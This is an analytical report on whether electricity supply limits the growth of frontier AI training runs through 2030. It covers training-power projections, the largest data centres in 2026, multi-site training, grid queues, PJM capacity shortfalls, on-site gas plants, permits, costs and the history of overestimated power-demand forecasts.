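Past trends imply that power demand grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. Epoch AI measured growth of 2.1- to 2.2-fold a year directly from the hardware behind leading models, so the method at least roughly reproduces past growth.

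To project future growth in power, EPRI and Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values from the ranges in the table and calculated the growth rate for each draw. The main estimate was 2.6-fold a year, and the middle 80% of results ran from 2.2 to 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would reach 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, with a main estimate of about 9 GW for 2030.

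Much of the range comes from efficiency and run length. If compute grows 4.2-fold, power grows 2.9-fold when both increase slowly and 2.3-fold when both increase quickly. The forecast is mostly higher than the historical trend because runs lengthen more slowly in it than they have before, so companies need larger clusters to reach the same total compute. But EPRI acknowledges that a company unwilling to train for longer may accept less compute rather than build a larger cluster. A breakthrough in chip efficiency could likewise lead to larger runs instead of lower power use, especially if power limits the size of runs.

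The range also leaves out a possible slowdown in scaling. EPRI's best guess is that training compute keeps growing, but it considers a slowdown possible before 2030 and almost certain by the 2030s, since power demand that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in a decade. EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the electricity, and it says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI adds that the lower end of the range fits the multi-gigawatt sites companies had already announced.

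The 4–16 GW is therefore an estimate of the power companies would need to stay on trend, not the power they will get. A timeline model that used it as a supply forecast would assume the growth it is meant to predict. To see the effect of a shortage, the modeller has to calculate the growth in compute from the growth in power, rather than the reverse. If the power available to the largest run stopped growing, training compute would still grow 1.5- to 1.8-fold a year, using the white paper's figures for efficiency and run length. Over five years, that is a factor of 7 to 20, compared with about 1,300 on the present trend.

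### The largest sites in 2026

These forecasts have become harder to check against actual training runs, because Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. Data centres are easier to track, because they show up in satellite images and building permits.

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, near the lower end of the range that EPRI forecast for training runs. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI found in June. Dividing the two rates suggests that computing capacity per watt at record sites has been rising by about 43% a year. This figure is based on about two years of records, but it supports the higher of the two estimates of chip efficiency.

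Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest AI data center in November 2026 by IT power, which covers computing hardware but not cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2, owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, in Tennessee at 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for others. That would put New Carlisle at about 1,240 megawatts and Colossus 2 at about 1,320, making Colossus 2 the larger site. A November entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also describes Colossus 2 as the largest in the world. But the estimates aren't precise enough to settle which is larger, since about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

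Either site has the capacity that EPRI expected the largest training run to need in 2028. But a company doesn't have to use a whole site for one run, and many sites handle several kinds of work at once.

The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI projects will have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Four others should reach between 1,500 and 2,000 megawatts by the end of that year. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be around 3,600 megawatts when Fairwater is complete, so the known projects fall short of the trend. However, Epoch AI counts only projects where construction has begun, and companies have taken some large sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

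Most of the growth in computing per watt has come from the chips themselves, and little from better cooling and servers. Llama's H100s accounted for 700 of every 1,700 watts, or 41%, and Epoch AI's breakdown for the newer GB200 servers gives the same share. Even a data centre that eliminated all its cooling, lighting and electrical losses could run only 40% more computing hardware on the same supply, while chips' computing per watt has been rising by that much every year or so.

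### How much of a company's power one run can use

A company's total power capacity is much larger than any single training run needs. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

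Few companies have said how they divide this between training and serving users. EPRI collected three cases, which measure different things in different years:

| Company | Measure | Training | Experiments | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | projected computing spending, 2024 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Google | energy for machine learning over three years, reported 2022 | 40% | not separated | 60% |
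| Facebook | AI power capacity, reported 2022 | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The Google and Facebook figures predate ChatGPT and include a lot of machine learning unrelated to chatbots, such as choosing what appears in a feed. OpenAI's case is the most relevant, but its "training" covers much more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending that same year.

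There is a theoretical reason to expect companies to split computing fairly evenly between training models and serving users. A better model makes each answer more valuable or cheaper to produce, and more users make a better model worth more, so a company that neglects either training or serving gains by moving computing towards it. EPRI cites this argument but doesn't treat it as proof of an equal split. If training runs stopped growing while the number of users kept rising, the share of computing used to serve them would go up.

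None of these shares measures how much of its power a company could give to one run while it lasts. A run that uses a third of a company's capacity for 100 days takes only 9% of its computing over the year. A modeller who treated that 9% as the most power the company could give to one run would underestimate the limit by a factor of nearly four. Epoch AI's 2024 guess for this limit was much higher than a third, at 80%. At that share, a company would need about 11 GW in total to power a 9 GW run in 2030, compared with 27 GW if it could spare only a third.

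The largest training runs can also grow faster than the world's installed AI computing, at least for a while. In September 2025 a single leading run used about 2.5% of that total while it was under way, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI expected the total to grow 2.3-fold a year. If the largest runs grow 4.2-fold a year, one run would use a quarter of the total after about four years. Epoch AI later estimated that the total tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would take about seven years. Once the largest run reached that share, it could grow only about as fast as the total.

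### Spreading one run over many sites

If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, a third of that would be 4 GW, the bottom of EPRI's range for 2030. No site now under construction will supply 4 GW by then, so the company would have to spread a training run of that size across several sites.

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. A company can split this work across sites by keeping a full copy of the model at each site and giving each site part of the batch. The sites then exchange and combine their adjustments, and every copy makes the same change before the next step begins. If the chips have to wait for this exchange, the run takes longer.

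Epoch AI's October 2025 design would place a data centre next to each of 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300–800 megawatts of capacity that goes unused on average. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would join the data centres into a 10 GW cluster of about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days at 30% of peak speed, the cluster could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times the size of the largest run at the time. The plants stand in for the capacity a company might find in their regions, and Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to have the power to spare.

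Beyond a certain batch size, adding more data to each training step barely improves the adjustment to the model, so a run needs a minimum number of consecutive steps. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). Extrapolating from published research, it estimates that the largest useful batch would be 1.1 billion tokens. The run would then need 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

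Epoch AI then allows the exchange between sites to take up to 5% of that time, about a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion parameters takes another 190 milliseconds if every link carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, which brings the total to just under the limit. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

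Distance matters less here than the capacity of the links. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but it is still affordable because a company can lay more fibres side by side. The whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

The batch size is the assumption most likely to cause problems. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens, one-seventeenth of the size the design requires. With batches that small, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the same network could make the run up to 80% longer. Faster links would recover most of that loss, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would remain and could lengthen the run by up to 9%. However, the design assumes that the whole run is training on a fixed body of text, which is the hardest kind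 of training to divide between sites. In practice, much of the computing would go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, which both need less communication.

Companies have already trained models across multiple sites on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini models at data centres in more than one metropolitan area, according to EPRI, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested a model with 340 billion parameters at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. A separate approach, training over the public internet on computers with many owners, relies on much slower connections. Epoch AI thinks its developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power to match the leading companies this decade.

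Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to enlarge single sites first. A long network adds points of failure, complicates the software, and requires permits, workers and materials in many places at once. A single large site is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, and a new method that needed constant communication might work only at a single site. The sites that opened or grew in 2026 fit this expectation.

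A single site becomes harder to expand once it needs several gigawatts. The highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry 6–7 GW over long distances, and the country's largest power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Power companies also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt or need less electricity than it ordered. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build clusters above 10 GW across linked sites, each accounting for a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

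Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that one campus could have 1–5 GW by 2030, while a company that linked its sites across the country could gather 2–45 GW for a single training run. A timeline model that caps runs at the size of the largest data centre could therefore predict a slowdown that companies could avoid by linking sites. For runs of 10 GW or more, the relevant forecast is the total power a company can get across all the sites it can link.

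## How new power for data centres gets built

A company planning a 1 GW data centre can buy electricity from the grid or generate it on site. Many companies do both, running their own generators until they are connected to the grid. Grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable, but a new gas plant for the grid takes at least four years. A company that can get smaller generators, a permit and a supply of gas may have its own power in one to three years.

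Much of the detail on both routes comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks individual sites and equipment orders and sells the data. Its business benefits when clients worry about power, so its figures are worth comparing with official ones.

### The grid route

The company first asks the local utility for a connection, and engineers study whether the existing wires can carry another gigawatt. Utilities receive many more requests than there are real projects. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that one Ohio utility had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024, and that for 68% of them the developer didn't control the land. Developers often ask several utilities at once to improve their chances, which lengthens the queue for everyone.

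If the region has no spare generating capacity, somebody also has to build a power plant, which needs its own connection study. This table gives typical times for the main steps.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Connect the data centre | up to 7 years in Northern Virginia |
| Connect a new power plant | median of 55 months |
| Get a large gas turbine or the plant's main transformer | 3–4 years |
| Plan and build a gas plant | at least 4 years, up to 6 for combined cycle |

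The Virginia figure comes from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The median for power plants, which was under 20 months in 2005, comes from Works in Progress. The other two figures come from *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026). Turbines and transformers used to take about 18 months. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat of its gas turbines to drive a steam turbine, which saves fuel but makes it the slowest kind of gas plant to build.

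The steps overlap, so the total time is less than their sum, but one slow step can still hold up the rest. In a typical case that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe, a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and circuit breakers. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay, while the customer may have had to post a large deposit.

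Shorter queues would only partly help. In PJM, projects with about 57 GW of capacity have already cleared their studies, though many such projects never start operating. Permits accounted for 29% of changes to project schedules there between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays for 23%. PJM now has a fast track for up to ten large projects that have a state's support. Their studies take about ten months, but the fast track doesn't speed up turbine deliveries.

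### How much the grid has in reserve

A grid operator needs more capacity than its expected peak demand, because some plants will fail and demand may exceed the forecast. PJM aims to limit shortages to one in ten years, which currently requires a reserve margin of about 20%. It secures this capacity through auctions, in which plant owners commit accredited capacity for a future year.

PJM reported that its capacity auction for 2027/28 fell 6,517 MW short of the requirement, the first shortfall since the auctions began in 2007. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that the auction for 2028/29 had fallen 6,831 MW short, leaving a reserve margin of 14.7%. The price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day, and only 525 MW of the capacity was new. So little was new partly because PJM held the auction about two years before the capacity is due, too late to start a gas plant that takes four years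 to build.

In a shortfall of this kind, PJM says it would run with thinner reserves and more risk. It wouldn't necessarily cut off customers. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) calls the situation a "transition gap", in which demand has temporarily grown faster than supply. But *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM would have shortages on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over 100 times its standard.

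The problem extends beyond PJM. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the reliability of the continent's grids. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW in ten years, up from 132 GW in the previous year's forecast. New data centres account for most of the growth. Utility Dive lists PJM, Texas, the central grid operator MISO and parts of the Pacific Northwest as the areas at high risk. NERC compiles the forecast from industry projections, so speculative data centres could inflate it.

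Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States adds barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year after closures. They subtract each region's peak demand and required reserves from its accredited supply, and find that the national remainder turns negative by 2027.

NERC's outlook for summer 2026 looks much healthier. Utility Dive reported that NERC counted 58 GW of additional summer capacity and that the number of areas at risk fell from six to four. These figures are compatible with SemiAnalysis's, because solar panels contribute a lot on a summer afternoon and very little on a winter evening. Analysts quoted by Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, called the summer a reprieve and said pressure from data centres would return by 2030.

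### Why a gigawatt of batteries counts for less

A battery rated at 1 GW for four hours stores 4 GWh. It can cover a 1 GW shortage for four hours, but can supply only 0.5 GW throughout a shortage that lasts eight. The first batteries on a grid are very useful because they remove the short shortages. The remaining shortages are longer, so each further battery helps less.

PJM's ratings show how fast this could happen. The figures below use its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29* to convert 1 GW of nameplate capacity into accredited megawatts.

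| 1 GW of | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | 2030/31 | 2032/33 | 2042/43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-hour batteries | 590 | 570 | 420 | 300 | 190 |
| 10-hour batteries | 780 | 760 | 660 | 560 | 470 |
| Sun-tracking solar | 100 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 780 | 750 | 730 | 740 | 750 |

A developer would need 1.7 GW of four-hour batteries to get 1 GW of accredited capacity in 2028/29, and 5.3 GW to get the same capacity in 2042/43. PJM uses the first two columns in its auctions. The later columns are only indicative and depend on an outside company's forecast of which plants will open and close.

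Solar starts low and stays low because PJM's risk of shortage is increasingly concentrated in winter. In an earlier analysis, PJM expected winter's share of the hours with a risk of shortage to rise from about 85% in 2027 to almost 99% in 2031.

The ratings measure what one more plant would add, so they understate what existing batteries and panels contribute on average. Elsewhere, MISO rates plants separately for each season, and in some congested parts of Texas, planners give new solar no credit.

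### The on-site route

A company that builds its own plant avoids the queue for a grid connection but takes on most of a utility's work. It has to raise the money, get an air permit, secure gas, buy the generators, find workers and keep the supply stable. The SemiAnalysis report *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) follows projects through these stages and finds delays at nearly all of them.

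The first step is to secure financing. A power plant for a data centre with 1 GW of computing hardware and no grid connection costs about $5 billion. Lenders want a customer committed to a long contract, the customer wants a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer that schedule without money for equipment deposits. Large technology companies can pay from their own funds, as xAI probably did. Others hire a specialist such as VoltaGrid, which owns the generators and sells electricity under a long contract.

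Choosing a generator involves a trade-off between price and speed. Pandey and colleagues collected the table's costs and lead times in late 2025.

| Generator | Typical unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
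| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | weeks to install, once delivered |

Reciprocating engines work like car engines but are far larger. Fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. By September 2026, turbine makers had no delivery slots open until after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and buyers had moved towards engines. One buyer took over another buyer's turbine order at 16% above the original price, or 46% above it with all costs included.

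An isolated plant also needs spare generators. Near Abilene, Texas, VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of engines for a site with 1.4 GW of computing hardware. Most of the extra capacity covers cooling and other overhead on the hottest days, and 10–17% covers breakdowns and maintenance. Some customers now need fewer spares because they accept more downtime. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for only 99% availability, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year.

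### Air permits and pipelines

American regulators classify a plant by the pollution it would release if it ran at full output all year. For most engines and simple turbines, 250 tons of any one pollutant triggers a full federal-style review, with air-quality modelling and public comment. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 250 MW of generators emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would release about 241 tons. A gigawatt of the same generators would release about 965 tons, nearly four times the threshold. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is already poor, the threshold is 25 tons.

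The law gives regulators a year to decide on an air permit once the application is complete. Developers have looked for ways around the wait. For its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI put the power plant just across the state border in Mississippi, where it could run "temporary" turbines for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

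The residents' complaints have some basis. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed turbines at its first Colossus site, according to a university analysis that Ostrovsky cites.

Fuel cells emit far less, so they often qualify for a lighter review. They cost up to twice as much as engines, and nobody has run them at gigawatt scale. Until recently, the largest fuel-cell plants were in the tens of megawatts.

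Gas supply depends heavily on location. A Texas developer building a pipeline within the state deals mainly with one state agency. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline for grid power plants that will serve a Meta data centre should take 19 months from the federal application to first gas. Even near a pipeline, a plant needs a contract for a fixed daily volume to be sure of its supply. One Texas campus has applied for a permit for 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW.

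### Keeping an isolated site stable

AI training is a difficult load for a small power system because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. At the first Colossus site, the load jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. Swings like these wear out turbine shafts. xAI added 150 MW of batteries to absorb them.

On a large grid, the spinning mass of hundreds of generators resists sudden changes. The grid also supplies a large surge of current during a short circuit, which trips the circuit breakers. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current in such a surge. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells deliver only 1.2 to 2 times theirs, so a site that relies on them needs extra equipment to clear its own faults.

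Solar panels and batteries need no air permit, pipeline or fuel, but reliability and size are obstacles to running a data centre on them. A site in Sparks, Nevada, built by the data-centre developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials, has run since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. That rate would mean about 70 hours of downtime a year, compared with six for the average American grid connection.

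Running a 1 GW data centre on batteries through a 14-hour winter night would take 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, over 200 times as much as the Nevada site has. The panels would also have to recharge the batteries during a short day while powering the data centre, and several cloudy days in a row would require even more storage. For now, most batteries at off-grid sites support gas generators. One supplier, Liberty Energy, said its data-centre customers install on average half as much battery power as gas power.

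### Sites running and sites delayed

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that about 3 GW of American computing hardware will run mainly on power generated on site by the end of 2026. They also count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for such sites, including 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. The 3 GW estimate is a better guide to what on-site generation has achieved, because the projects behind the orders still need permits, gas and workers, and some turbine buyers have no site.

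The equipment at operating plants shows that developers prefer whatever arrives soonest. Meta's 200 MW plant in New Albany, Ohio, has 15 turbines of three models and 15 engines. OpenAI's Abilene campus has ten turbines with a combined 360 MW. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.3 GW of operating capacity at Abilene and none yet at OpenAI's six other US Stargate sites.

Larger projects were soon to follow. In September, OpenAI was about to start up the 1.4 GW site that VoltaGrid supplies, which uses more than 500 engines. Google is installing 930 MW of turbines at an off-grid campus in Texas. Microsoft signed contracts for over 5 GW of on-site capacity in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

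Project Jupiter, a 1.3 GW campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has had more trouble than most. In November 2025 its developers applied for two gas plants, each planned to emit just under the 250-ton limit. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers promised to cap it at 248.9. State officials replied that they couldn't enforce a cap so close to the limit. The developers lowered it to 245 tons, and the public sent in 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developers withdrew both plans and switched to fuel cells.

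That cut the expected emissions to about 37 tons but didn't end the dispute. In August the state's supreme court halted the permit proceedings, and in September it refused to let them resume. The site's gas pipeline still had no approved route when its August deadline passed. The pipeline company now promises gas in February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect it in April or May, and the full 2.45 GW of generation in mid-2028. Nebius, a cloud company, made a similar change in New Jersey, replacing a planned combustion plant with 328 MW of fuel cells.

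### What the power for 1 GW costs

The $5 billion on-site plant and Epoch AI's $44 billion per gigawatt of server power add up to $49 billion, so doubling the price of the plant would raise the total by only about 10%.

At late-2025 engine prices, the 1.64 GW of engines needed for each gigawatt of hardware would have cost $2.8–3.3 billion. The newer $5 billion figure may be higher because prices have risen, or because it covers more equipment or a more expensive mix of generators.

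Grid power is also cheap by comparison. At PJM's capped price, 1 GW of accredited capacity costs $119 million a year. Without the cap, the auction would have cleared at $554.72 per megawatt per day, or $202 million a year for 1 GW, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The electricity itself costs more. Ostrovsky puts American prices since 2000 at roughly 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation. At 15 cents, using 1 GW all year costs $1.3 billion, although large customers usually pay less.

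Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power comes to $6 billion a year over five years. Even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would be 18% of the total annual cost. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives $32 billion for the 1.2 GW Abilene site, which is slightly less per gigawatt.

How much a company should pay to get power sooner depends on what the computing earns. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues put the revenue from renting out AI computing at $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, a six-month delay would cost $5–6 billion in revenue, as much as the power plant itself. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that a company selling access to its own models could earn $100 billion per gigawatt per year, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. That figure applies only to chips that serve paying customers,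 and much of an AI company's computing goes to research instead.

Revenue overstates the cost of waiting if the company can also postpone buying its chips. The data centre costs $44 billion over five years, or $8.8 billion a year. Subtracting that from the lower revenue figure leaves $1–3 billion a year. A company earning that much wouldn't pay an extra $5 billion to start one year earlier, but it might if it had already bought the chips or if its revenue were near the higher figure.

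### Whether power is the binding constraint

Those who consider power the tightest limit base their case on the grid. CSIS argues that access to advanced chips has become a secondary concern, because the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already have. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, compares the available power with what the installed chips could use, and concludes that energy limits the United States. In 2025 Anthropic warned that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for such growth. PJM's shortfalls and NERC's forecasts also support this view.

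Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will "probably" keep up with demand. Energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can likely afford the power. American generation barely grew for decades, but demand barely grew either, so that record is weak evidence of how fast supply could respond.

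PJM's auctions and Epoch AI's argument conflict less than they seem to, because the auctions measure how much power the grid can guarantee to all its customers at the worst hour, while Epoch AI considers how much a few very rich customers can get from any source. SemiAnalysis accepts both points. It predicts that the grid will run out of spare capacity and that on-site plants will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

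Paying more can move a buyer to the front of the queue for turbines, but it can't increase next year's output if every factory is full. The cost argument therefore holds where there are substitutes, and so far engines and fuel cells have been good ones. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and Innio, another engine maker, plans to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

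Data centres could also use the grid's spare capacity outside peak hours. Ostrovsky writes that the grid would have room for another 76 GW if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equal to about 22 hours at full power, by partly shutting down at peak times. A Duke University report described by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, estimates roughly 100 GW. A data centre that reliably switches off during a shortage doesn't need accredited capacity for those hours.

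PJM is developing rules of this kind, called "connect and manage", as part of a package that includes an emergency purchase of new capacity (Patel 2026, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*). Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. SemiAnalysis doubts that it will spread soon, because of commercial and regulatory obstacles.

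### Chips, finance and local opposition in late 2026

Chips appear to limit the industry as a whole more than power does at the end of 2026. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If power were already the main limit everywhere, companies would have little reason to keep buying every chip they can get. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to another entry. Since chips are becoming about 40% more efficient annually, the power needed to run them must have grown about 1.9-fold.

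This evidence is indirect. Companies may buy chips for buildings that will get power later, and there is no public data on how many chips are sitting unused. This comparison doesn't count memory as a separate limit because manufacturers package AI chips with their own fast memory, so a memory shortage appears as a chip shortage.

Finance seems a weaker constraint for the largest companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 22 GW, close to the 21 GW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to add this year. The match is partly luck, since some of the money goes abroad or into later projects. But both figures exceed the 15 GW of accredited capacity that the same researchers expect the grid to add annually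 for all customers. Smaller developers have more trouble raising money, because an on-site plant requires billions of dollars before any customer pays.

Local opposition has stopped individual projects but has not yet slowed total construction much. Latitude Media reported that the research firm Data Center Watch found at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that officials had delayed or blocked because of local opposition. That is about a tenth of what the big technology companies will spend this year. Local governments in several states have adopted or considered moratoria. Opponents often target a project's power supply, as they did in New Mexico, so some delays that look like permit problems are partly political.

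Power is therefore most likely to limit new gigawatt sites that want grid service between 2027 and 2029. The data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their electricity in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. Newer sites are seeking power after the rush began, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect utilities and other generators to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity in each of 2026 and 2027. Whether chips remain a tighter limit than power depends largely on how much of the 75 GW of on-site capacity on order becomes working plants.

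### China and the Gulf

AI in China is limited by chips rather than power. After visiting the country's AI centres in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", Fortune (2025) reported. By Epoch AI's figures, the 30 GW that American AI data centres might need by late 2027 is about 5% of average American generation but only 2.5% of China's. Export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and in November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

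The Gulf states have plentiful gas and money, so their main risks are disruptions such as war. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing worldwide.

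## How accurate short-term power and demand forecasts have been

Estimates of whether power will limit AI in the late 2020s depend on other forecasts, such as PJM's expected peak demand, developers' plans for on-site power plants and AI companies' planned opening dates for data centers. Utilities have long overestimated demand, and power-plant developers have long overestimated how much capacity they will build. Forecasts of AI's power use have so far tended to be too low.

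### Demand that never came

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from the late 1940s to the early 1970s. In 1974, utilities' combined forecast was that peak demand would grow by over 7% a year for the next decade. Then fuel prices rose sharply, customers economised, and growth fell to between 2% and 3% a year. A utility that planned for 7% and got 2.5% would have overestimated demand by 24% after five years and by 54% after ten.

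The utilities lowered their forecasts almost every year, but for most of a decade each new one was still too high. Analysts called the chart of these forecasts the "NERC fan", after the reliability council that collected them, because each year's line rises less steeply than the one before. By 1983 forecast growth was down to around 3%, which was about right. That year a group of public utilities in Washington State, which had started building five nuclear reactors to meet the expected demand, defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

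The next famous overestimate came in a 1999 *Forbes* article, in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within ten years. Among other things, they assumed that a typical computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory redid the calculation with more realistic figures and got a total about eight times smaller. In 2010 data centres used only about 2% of the country's electricity. Most of the error was in Huber and Mills's estimate of how much electricity the internet was already using, rather than in their projection.

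Koomey and Masanet write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour, although they consider the electricity used to run AI easier to analyse than the effects of what people do with it.

### Requests for data-centre power

Utilities now base part of their forecasts on requests from data-centre developers. Developers often ask several utilities at once, so more than one forecast can include the same project.

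Requests for power can far exceed real demand, as they have in Texas. In April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing over 410 GW of requests from large customers, mostly data centres, on a grid whose record peak is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article, judge that 311 GW of this is "phantom" demand. The remaining 99 GW would still more than double the state's peak. Knuhtsen et al. also report that speculative requests slowed after Texas began requiring developers to prove that they control the land and to pay a study fee of at least $100,000.

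Utilities' screening doesn't remove the problem. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) reports that American utilities had 303 GW of "high confidence" commitments to large customers in early 2026. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of American data centres in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, including those already running. It also estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in a year, a rate at which connecting 303 GW would take about 30 years.

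BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW is 52% higher than the figure it gave for 2030 seven months earlier, which works out at 78 GW. It rose mainly because another 101 GW of projects had been announced. But companies that have never built a data centre account for 52 of the 100 largest American projects, or 87 GW, so a forecast that rises with announcements may also reflect some of those companies' optimism.

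A demand forecast that is too high can raise what customers pay for electricity. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and Ostrovsky cites observers who blame flawed forecasts by the regional grid operator rather than actual growth in demand. Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts, had a much smaller increase despite its many data centres. This comparison suggests that forecasts may have contributed to the rise, but the two markets also differ in other ways.

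### Power plants planned and built

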